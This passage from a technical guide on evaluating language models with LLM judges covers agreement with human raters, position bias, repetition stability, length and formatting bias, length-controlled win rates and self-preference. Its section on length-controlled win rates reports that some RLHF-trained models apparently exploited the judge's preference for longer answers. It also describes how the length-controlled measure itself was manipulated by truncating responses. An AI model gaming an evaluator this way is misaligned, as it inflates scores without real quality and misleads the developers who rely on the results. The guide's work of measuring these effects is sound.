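The judge and people ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. One pair was ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. People gave the small model a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%, while the judge gave them 46.8% and 61.4%. The other pair was two versions of the same model, trained on 10,000 and 52,000 examples.

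The AlpacaFarm researchers did not consider either swap a major mistake, since they did not expect large real differences between those systems. But a developer might well have to choose between two such versions, and the judge would have picked the one people liked less. The wide range of systems, from a raw LLaMA model to GPT-4, also made a high correlation easier to achieve. Among the six systems that the researchers had trained themselves, there was one swap and the correlation was 0.94.

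The comparison tested the simulated preferences used for training as well as the judge. For most of the methods, the researchers trained one version on simulated preferences and another on human preferences. The judge evaluated the first version, and people evaluated the second.

AlpacaEval, which grew out of this project, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare models' responses with a baseline's on the same 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, or 0.98 after they corrected for response length. They called the Arena a "silver standard" because its users may pay more attention to surface features than to harder-to-check qualities such as factual accuracy.

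These correlations depend on which models the ranking includes. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared benchmarks on a set of nine models and found a correlation with Chatbot Arena of only 0.82 for the corrected version of AlpacaEval and 0.83 for MT-Bench. The figure is also unstable with so few models. Moving one of the nine by three places lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement similar to AlpacaFarm's on individual items but much weaker agreement on rankings. Users uploaded their own data, asked for an analysis and chose between reports by two unnamed models, with no option to declare a tie. Three judges then evaluated 500 of the same pairs.

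| Judge | Agreement with users on single pairs | Spearman correlation with users' ranking of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The judges' errors were systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. A difference like this consistently helps some models and hurts others. Chance probably also explains some of the gap, since each model appears only about 83 times in 500 pairs and its win rate could easily be off by 5 percentage points. The judge that ranked the models best also agreed best with users on single pairs, but only by a tiny margin.

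Before using a judge to compare models, a team should therefore check both kinds of agreement. A correct ranking of models is not enough if the team wants to filter individual responses or choose the best of several.

### How much agreement to expect

The agreement rate that makes a judge good depends on the task, because people agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others. Each project therefore needs its own human baseline. Quan puts the usual rate for human preferences at 60% to 75%, and the annotators in that study agreed 74% of the time. People choosing the more persuasive of two arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56.0% of the time.

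People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had originally called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better.

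This does not mean that 68% is the most a judge could achieve. Suppose each person has a stable preference between the two responses but reports it correctly with probability *p*, independently each time. Two of that person's verdicts match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. A judge that always identified the stable preference would therefore match a single verdict 80% of the time. (The sample is small, so the true figure could be quite different.)

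The researchers tested an ordinary prompted judge only on pairs with a "much better" verdict, since the other verdicts were too inconsistent. The judge agreed with the participants 59.6% of the time. By the same reasoning, the limit on agreement for these clearer verdicts is about 85%, so noise in the human answers cannot explain most of the judge's errors.

### A fair comparison with human raters

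A judge that always gives the typical verdict has a real advantage in that it can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. If each person gives the typical verdict 80% of the time and errors are independent, two people agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

Measuring the judge against a majority vote, but raters against each other, gives the judge a false advantage because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's verdict. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judge agreed with the majority more than raters agreed with each other, and warned about this problem.

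Researchers can avoid giving the judge an advantage over people by comparing it with each rater separately, as Zheng and colleagues did. Alternatively, researchers can give people the same advantage by measuring how often each rater agrees with the combined verdict of the others.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows how much the result can depend on how agreement among people is measured. Nine students scored the readability of 124 pieces of code. The judge, Mistral Large, agreed with their median score at 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the students agreed with each other at only 0.23. But comparing each student with the median of the other eight gave 0.40. The students scored higher than the judge on this measure, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

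The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on nine sets of human scores for code summaries, descriptions of code changes and readability. All three models were significantly below the human baseline on every set. This is strong evidence against assuming that a newer model will match people on such tasks. However, the prompts were written for older judges, and alpha also falls if a judge ranks items well but consistently scores them higher or lower than people do.

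The judge's advantage over human raters sometimes holds in a fairer comparison. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. When the researchers set aside one rater at a time, the judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as that person did in 84.1% of comparisons. This figure counts ties in the judge's favor, so it somewhat overstates how often the judge was better.

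Testing a judge only on items that people disagree about can also exaggerate its advantage over human raters. On code summaries whose accuracy and completeness were most disputed, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement between people was close to zero. Human agreement was bound to be low because the researchers had chosen these summaries for the raters' disagreement. When they put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters to select the disputed items, that person appeared to have about the same advantage.

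Finally, a disagreement is not always the judge's mistake. In 37 of the DSArena comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Sun and colleagues found that in these comparisons users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the three judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. This does not prove that the users were wrong, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. A specialist would have to check the analyses to find out. A team can have a specialist check a sample of the cases where its own judge and raters disagree before it changes the prompt to match the raters more closely.

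## Checking that verdicts survive reordering and repetition

A judge's verdict should not depend on which response comes first in the prompt, or change when the same prompt is run again. Two tests check for this without human labels. In a swap test, the judge compares the same two responses twice, with their order reversed the second time. In a repetition test, it receives the same prompt several times.

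A swap test of responses X and Y can turn out in several ways:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Stable preference for X |
| X | Y | The judge chose the first response both times |
| Y | X | The judge chose the second response both times |
| Tie | X or Y | The judge was undecided in one order only |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |

A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose the response in a particular position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that if reordering the responses changes the verdict, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, whichever response is better.

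### Vicuna against ChatGPT

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran one of the first swap tests. This is a different team from the one that tested ChatGPT on news summaries. The test used the 80 questions from Vicuna's original evaluation. The judge saw two responses, scored each from 1 to 10 and then explained its scores. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment.

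| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

A developer using ChatGPT as the judge could have reported that Vicuna almost always lost to ChatGPT or that it usually won, just by choosing the order of the responses. ChatGPT favored the second response and GPT-4 the first. GPT-4's verdicts were much more stable when one model was clearly weaker, as Alpaca was. Swapping the order often changed GPT-4's verdict when its scores for the two responses were within a point, but rarely did when they were three or more points apart.

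Averaging Vicuna's two win rates against ChatGPT gives

(2.5% + 82.5%) / 2 = 42.5%

which looks like a fairly close contest. But the published counts imply that Vicuna won in both orders on only one or two questions. It won just 2 questions when its response came first, so it can't have won more than 2 both times. If it had won none both times, at least 2 + 66 = 68 verdicts would have changed, instead of 66. A judge with no position bias could produce the same 42.5% by preferring Vicuna in both orders on 34 questions. A report that gives only the average can't distinguish these two judges, so it should also give the number of verdicts that changed.

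The same calculation for GPT-4 gives Vicuna an average win rate of 37.5%, with between 12 and 19 wins in both orders.

### Four remedies and what they gained

Three of the researchers then compared the Vicuna and ChatGPT responses, and their majority verdict became the standard. Each researcher agreed with it 71.7% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54. These figures somewhat overstate their agreement, because each researcher's vote helped determine the majority. ChatGPT's kappa against the same standard was only 0.06, barely better than chance.

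Wang and colleagues tried four remedies, adding them one after another:

| Method | ChatGPT: accuracy (kappa) | Cost | GPT-4: accuracy (kappa) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then reasons | 44.4% (0.06) | $0.10 | 52.7% (0.24) | $2.00 |
| Reasons first, then scores | 52.6% (0.23) | $0.10 | 56.5% (0.29) | $2.00 |
| Average of three samples | 53.2% (0.24) | $0.17 | 58.7% (0.30) | $3.19 |
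| Average of six samples | 55.6% (0.27) | $0.34 | 60.9% (0.33) | $6.38 |
| Three samples in each order | 58.7% (0.31) | $0.34 | 62.5% (0.37) | $6.38 |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of items | 71.3% (0.52) | $18.30 | 73.8% (0.56) | $23.10 |

Asking for reasons before the scores cost nothing extra and raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Drawing several samples at a more random setting and averaging their scores raised accuracy slightly further.

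Compared with taking six samples in one order, which cost the same, running both orders gained 3.1 points for ChatGPT and 1.6 for GPT-4, or between one and three questions out of 80. These figures understate how much swapping would help a team that always shows its own model first, because the one-order results in the table average over randomly chosen orders.

The last remedy sends the least stable items to people. After three samples in each order, every question has six verdicts. Wang and colleagues measured how mixed these were by their entropy:

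H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the six verdicts with a given outcome, and the sum runs over wins, ties and losses. Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 1, and two of each outcome give 1.58. The 16 questions with the highest entropy went to the human raters.

This appeared to let ChatGPT match an average rater for 39% less than the $30 cost of paying one person the minimum wage to label everything. But the people who decided the 16 questions had also set the standard, so their answers were bound to count as correct. The published figures imply that ChatGPT was right on 41 of the other 64 questions, or 64%. They also imply that it had been right on about 6 of the 16 questions that went to people, compared with about 9 expected in a random 16. Unstable verdicts were therefore a useful sign of which items a person should check, although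 the sample is small.

### Near-identical answers

Zheng and colleagues made the swap test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. The two answers were often so similar that even people might not have been able to choose between them.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
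| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The judges often chose the first answer even though they could have declared a tie. GPT-3.5 had favored the second response in Wang and colleagues' test, so the direction of the model's bias is not fixed. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues swapped the assistants' names, the model's consistency rose to 56.2%.

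GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5% when a shorter prompt left out the warning against position bias. Wang and colleagues' prompt had contained a similar warning, so telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers seems to do little.

GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject, with the same verdict in both orders on 86% of math and coding questions but only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the judges' confident verdicts on math and coding were often wrong, so the higher figure does not mean GPT-4 is a better judge of math.

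### Declaring a tie or randomizing the order

Zheng and colleagues describe two ways to deal with position bias. The cautious one, which they used in their study of agreement with people, is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. The other is to run each comparison once in a random order, which takes half as many runs.

Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 100 questions. It prefers X in both orders on 30 questions and Y in both orders on 20. On the other 50, it picks whichever response comes first.

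- **With the tie rule,** X has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 55%.
- **With a random order,** X wins its 30 questions and about half of the other 50, so its win rate is again about 55%. Luck typically moves this figure by 3 or 4 percentage points.

Judging each question once, with the answers in random order, takes 100 calls instead of 200, and a team could use the other 100 on new questions. In this example, 200 questions in random order and 100 questions in both orders give about the same standard error, roughly 3.5 points. Adding questions would be the better choice if the judge changed fewer than half of its verdicts, and running both orders would be better if it changed more than half.

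Randomizing the order of responses works only for averages over many questions. A team that wants to filter individual responses needs to run each comparison in both orders, because a single verdict may be due entirely to position. Measuring the size of this effect also requires running both orders on at least a sample.

Neither method recovers the judge's full preference. X won 60% of the 50 questions on which the judge had a stable preference, but position bias lowered its overall win rate to 55%. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates this effect by including position as a separate term in a statistical model. For one judge, Llama-4-Scout, the sensitivity to quality measured by averaging both orders was only 54% of the value measured after adjusting for position. Averaging treats both candidates equally but can understate the gap between them.

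Single-answer grading has no second response to swap, but the order of the scores in the scoring guide could still affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test that rearranges the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Position bias in newer judges

Judges in 2026 vary widely in how much they favour one position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap was 19.2 percentage points for the small open model Qwen 3 8B, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models were not always better, and GPT-5.4 had a gap of 8.3 points, though its built-in reasoning was switched off.

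This measure misses a judge that changes many verdicts in both directions, because the changes cancel out. The share of verdicts that change with the order is therefore worth reporting too. Norman and colleagues measured this share for 16 judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose items have objectively correct answers.

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from SummEval, order affected 908 of the model's comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in just one.

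Close comparisons remain difficult. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarize 200 science articles from The Guardian at a fixed length, and four judges had to pick the better of two summaries. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed with the order of the summaries, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Most judges favored the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. Adding an "Equal" option and having the judge reflect before deciding reduced the share of inconsistent results by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether these changes also brought the verdicts closer to people's.

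The eight judges in *LLMAdBench*, the advertising test, failed the swap test on 31.4% of items on average. Even the most stable one failed on 24.4%.

Reasoning at length may nearly eliminate position bias when a question has a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer from A to D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 15.3 percentage points with the position of the answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut this to 5.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning turned on was almost unaffected by position.

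This is only indirect evidence about judging, because two good responses to an open question may have no correct ranking. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasoned before answering, was the most stable of the four judges in Zarei and colleagues' test, but its verdicts still changed on about a quarter of the pairs. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. A team should therefore run the swap test in the language its judge will work in.

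### When changed verdicts do little harm

A judge that fails many swap tests can still rank candidates reasonably well. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models judge pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Most of the verdicts that changed were on pairs that people had rated close in quality. If both orders count equally, a changed verdict amounts to a tie, which has little effect on the ranking when the texts are almost equally good.

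On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges, overall consistency correlated only weakly with ranking accuracy (0.56), and that correlation was statistically uncertain. Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart correlated much more strongly with accuracy (0.90), though this is based on only 12 combinations of judge and data set.

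A swap test is more informative if it reports results separately for pairs where one response is clearly better and pairs where the two are close. Changed verdicts on clear pairs suggest that the judge is missing differences people find obvious. Changed verdicts on close pairs matter less, unless the models being compared are themselves close in quality.

### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge's verdict can change even if the prompt does not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good responses to each of 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one, so a judge that picks the same response in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%.

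The average flip rate was 13.6%. About a third of the tasks had no changes, but 28% had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some of this variation may come from position bias rather than randomness.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and repeating one prompt can't reveal this variation.

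Scores also varied when the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average gap between the two responses was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, so a single pair of scores could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

A majority vote over several runs makes the result more stable. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the least stable tasks, even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. A practical approach is to run every comparison a few times, then use more runs or human review for those with mixed results.

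Voting cannot correct a judge that is usually wrong. If each run independently has a 60% chance of picking the better response, a majority of 11 runs picks it about 75% of the time. At 40%, the majority picks it only about 25% of the time, so voting makes the result more consistent but less accurate.

Repetition can also help select training data. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, had GPT-4 rank seven models' responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings. Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the best response to the worst. Training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings gave an average MT-Bench score of 7.91 across six languages, compared with 7.71 for training on all of them. Training on a random half gave lower scores in every language, so the improvement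 did not come just from using less data. However, GPT-4 models both ranked the training data and graded the result, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to GPT-4's preferences.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. It also had the largest position bias, because it kept making the same order-dependent choices. A repetition test that never changes the order would miss this bias.

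*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with nine human raters, using single-answer grading so that response order played no part. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34 respectively, so the more consistent judge agreed with people slightly less. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low correlations, since the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. But all the responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so the exact figures may not apply to responses from better models.

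Verdicts can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. A judge that always chose the longer response, for example, would pass both the swap and repetition tests. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT give its reasons first and averaged three samples, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses fell from 82.5% to 35.0%, but accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 53.2%. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample judgments, it became more consistent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

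## Checking for preference for length, style and the judge's own kind of text

Swapping the order of two responses can't reveal or correct a judge's preference for longer responses, bullet points or its own way of writing. These preferences are harder to deal with than position bias, because length and formatting can make a response better.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preference into desirability and the amount of information in the response. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. The amount of information does depend on length, and in the paper's experiments this was how length affected verdicts. A correction that penalizes all extra length will therefore also penalize useful detail.

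People share some of these preferences. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval, which compares models with a baseline on 805 instructions, originally had no correction for length because human raters also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that the judge's preference could be exploited in ways that would probably not have worked on people. A preference for length or style is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what differences in quality justify. Researchers usually estimate this excess by having people judge the same pairs of answers.

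### Adding words without adding content

The simplest test of length bias is to make a response longer without making it better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2 (9%).

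With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also crude, and a judge that detects a repeated list may still favor length in general. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues had it answer the instructions again with an added request for as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise but keep all the necessary information, its win rate was 22.9%. Some of this 41-point difference may reflect real differences in quality, since such requests can change what an answer contains.

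*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content with two sets of answer pairs. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. A good judge should call these pairs a tie or prefer the shorter version. For the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete. The length score below is the share of the first set on which the judge preferred the longer text, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

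| Judge | Length score on padded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three judges favored padding, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly the other way. Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a difference of only six pairs, though, so it may have had no real preference. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, but those pairs are a less clean test of padding.

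The judge's prompt also affected the result. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Rewriting a prompt that produced no length bias in one project may therefore introduce some.

A reader can run the same test on 50 responses from their own project. A model pads each one, a person checks that the padding adds nothing, and the judge compares the two versions in both orders. If the judge picks the padded version in 33 or more of the 50 pairs, it probably has a bias toward length, because a judge without a preference would do that less than 2% of the time. The test also needs some truncated responses, because a judge that always preferred the shorter text would pass the padding test.

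### Length-controlled win rates

A developer who finds a length bias can try to remove it from the results afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval by estimating what a candidate's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They begin with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's response:

P(candidate wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

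The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The three terms are:

- **Model:** how much better or worse the candidate is than the baseline overall.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(*d* / *s*). Here *d* is how much longer the candidate's response is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this candidate. The tanh function levels off, so a response gains little from becoming extremely long.
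- **Instruction:** how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, multiplied by a number that reflects how much this matters for the candidate.

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Fit the regression to the judge's verdicts on the 805 instructions.
2. Set the length term to zero and leave the other terms as they are.
3. Recalculate the probability for every instruction and take the average, which is the length-controlled win rate.

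Suppose φ is 1 and the model and instruction terms are both 0, so the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline. If its response is one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the predicted probability of winning is 68%. At two standard deviations it is 72%. Setting the length term to zero brings both probabilities back to 50%.

With this correction, the win rates of the concise, ordinary and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places in the ranking. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

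Correcting for length raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge rewarded length more than Arena users did. If Arena users had rewarded it as much as the judge, removing its effect should have lowered the correlation. However, the evidence for an improvement is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

The correction removes the whole effect of length, even where the extra length makes a response better. If one candidate writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the correction may remove some of its advantage. A team should therefore report win rates with and without the correction, and have people look at some of the longer responses if the two rates favor different candidates.

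A developer can still influence the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed the length instructions given to a small Llama 3 model, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. Dubois and colleagues manipulated the measure more deliberately by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the size of the length term reduced it only to 12.2%.

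A simpler correction is to calculate the win rate separately for pairs where the candidate's response is longer than the baseline's and pairs where it is shorter, then average the two. This gave a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. Both groups need enough pairs, and the second will have too few if the candidate's responses are nearly always longer.

A team can test whether length could change a decision by running one candidate three times, asking for concise answers, for detail and for neither. If its win rate moves by more than the gap between the candidates the team wants to compare, length could decide the comparison. In AlpacaEval, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its uncorrected win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, moving it above the ordinary version of Mixtral, which had 18.3%.

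### Headings, bullets and bold text

Chat models often format their answers in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers to test how much this affects a judge. Each pair had the same content, once in markdown and once in plain prose, and was shown in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | Style score | Math and reasoning questions | Creative writing |
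|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

On math and reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to follow, so Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close to them at 53%, but the other four judges preferred markdown on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With two people and 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 10 points, so there is some doubt that the judge at 73% favors markdown more than people do, but no doubt that the one at 97% does.

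Soumik concluded that style bias was much larger than position bias, which was at most 0.04 for any judge. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the position test used identical responses, which are easy to judge as ties. Order still mattered on real MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts conflicted, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%.

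The study mainly compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but a strong preference for markdown remained.

Combining step-by-step reasoning, five scored criteria and judging each pair in both orders raised agreement with people the most. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, agreement rose from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The combination did little to reduce style bias, and Claude's style score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A higher agreement rate therefore does not mean that a style bias has gone away.

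A developer can test the judge for style bias with about 50 responses from the project, each written once in prose and once with headings and bullets, with the same content. The judge and at least two people compare the versions. If the judge chooses the formatted version much more often than the people do, it has a style bias. To see whether the bias affects the project's results, the developer can strip the formatting from all the candidates' real responses and run the judge again. If the win rates change a lot, formatting caused part of the original gap.

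Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them. Removing them is safer, because judges often fail to ignore them when told to. But removal is a poor choice when users need the formatting, as with code or tables, or when the instruction asks for bullet points. Dubois and colleagues suggest an alternative: adding a formatting term to their regression and setting it to zero, as they do for length.

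### Separating self-preference from quality

When GPT-4 compares its own responses with a much weaker model's, it should prefer its own nearly every time because they are usually better. Self-preference is only the part of that preference that quality does not justify. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures it as the score a judge gives its own response minus a "gold" score that stands for the response's real quality. The hard part is getting the gold score, which can come from people, an answer key or judges unrelated to the one being tested.

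Zheng and colleagues compared model judges with human votes to see whether the models favored their own responses. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models and the data were limited, they could not determine whether the models had a preference for their own responses. Beike's earlier ranking study was just as inconclusive, because ChatGPT gave its own responses the highest scores but people also liked them best.

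Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a way to detect it without human labels. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 2,000 news articles and then judged the summaries in pairs. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 65% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55% of the time. If they agreed about quality, the two rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one of the judges is overrating itself. (These rates are invented, but the real ones added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.)

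Any team with two judges can repeat this test on its own data. The test doesn't show which judge's ratings are skewed, or why. If two models favor different kinds of summary, each would write the kind it favors and then prefer its own summaries, even without recognizing them as its own.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text partly because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with this ability. They present this as evidence of a causal link but not proof. They also labeled each summary with its source and then switched the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own, even when the label was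 false. On the other set, switching the labels made no clear difference. Leaving model names out of the judge's prompt avoids this effect of labels.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks because they could check the answers without relying on taste. They had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On math problems where exactly one answer was right, the two strongest judges were correct more than 95% of the time when they chose their own, so most of their preference for their own answers was justified.

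The same judges did badly when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of the math comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Both results can be true because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and the judge's own answer is right on 90. If the judge chooses its own answer on 85 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10, then 85 of its 93 votes for itself are correct (91%), but it also chose its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

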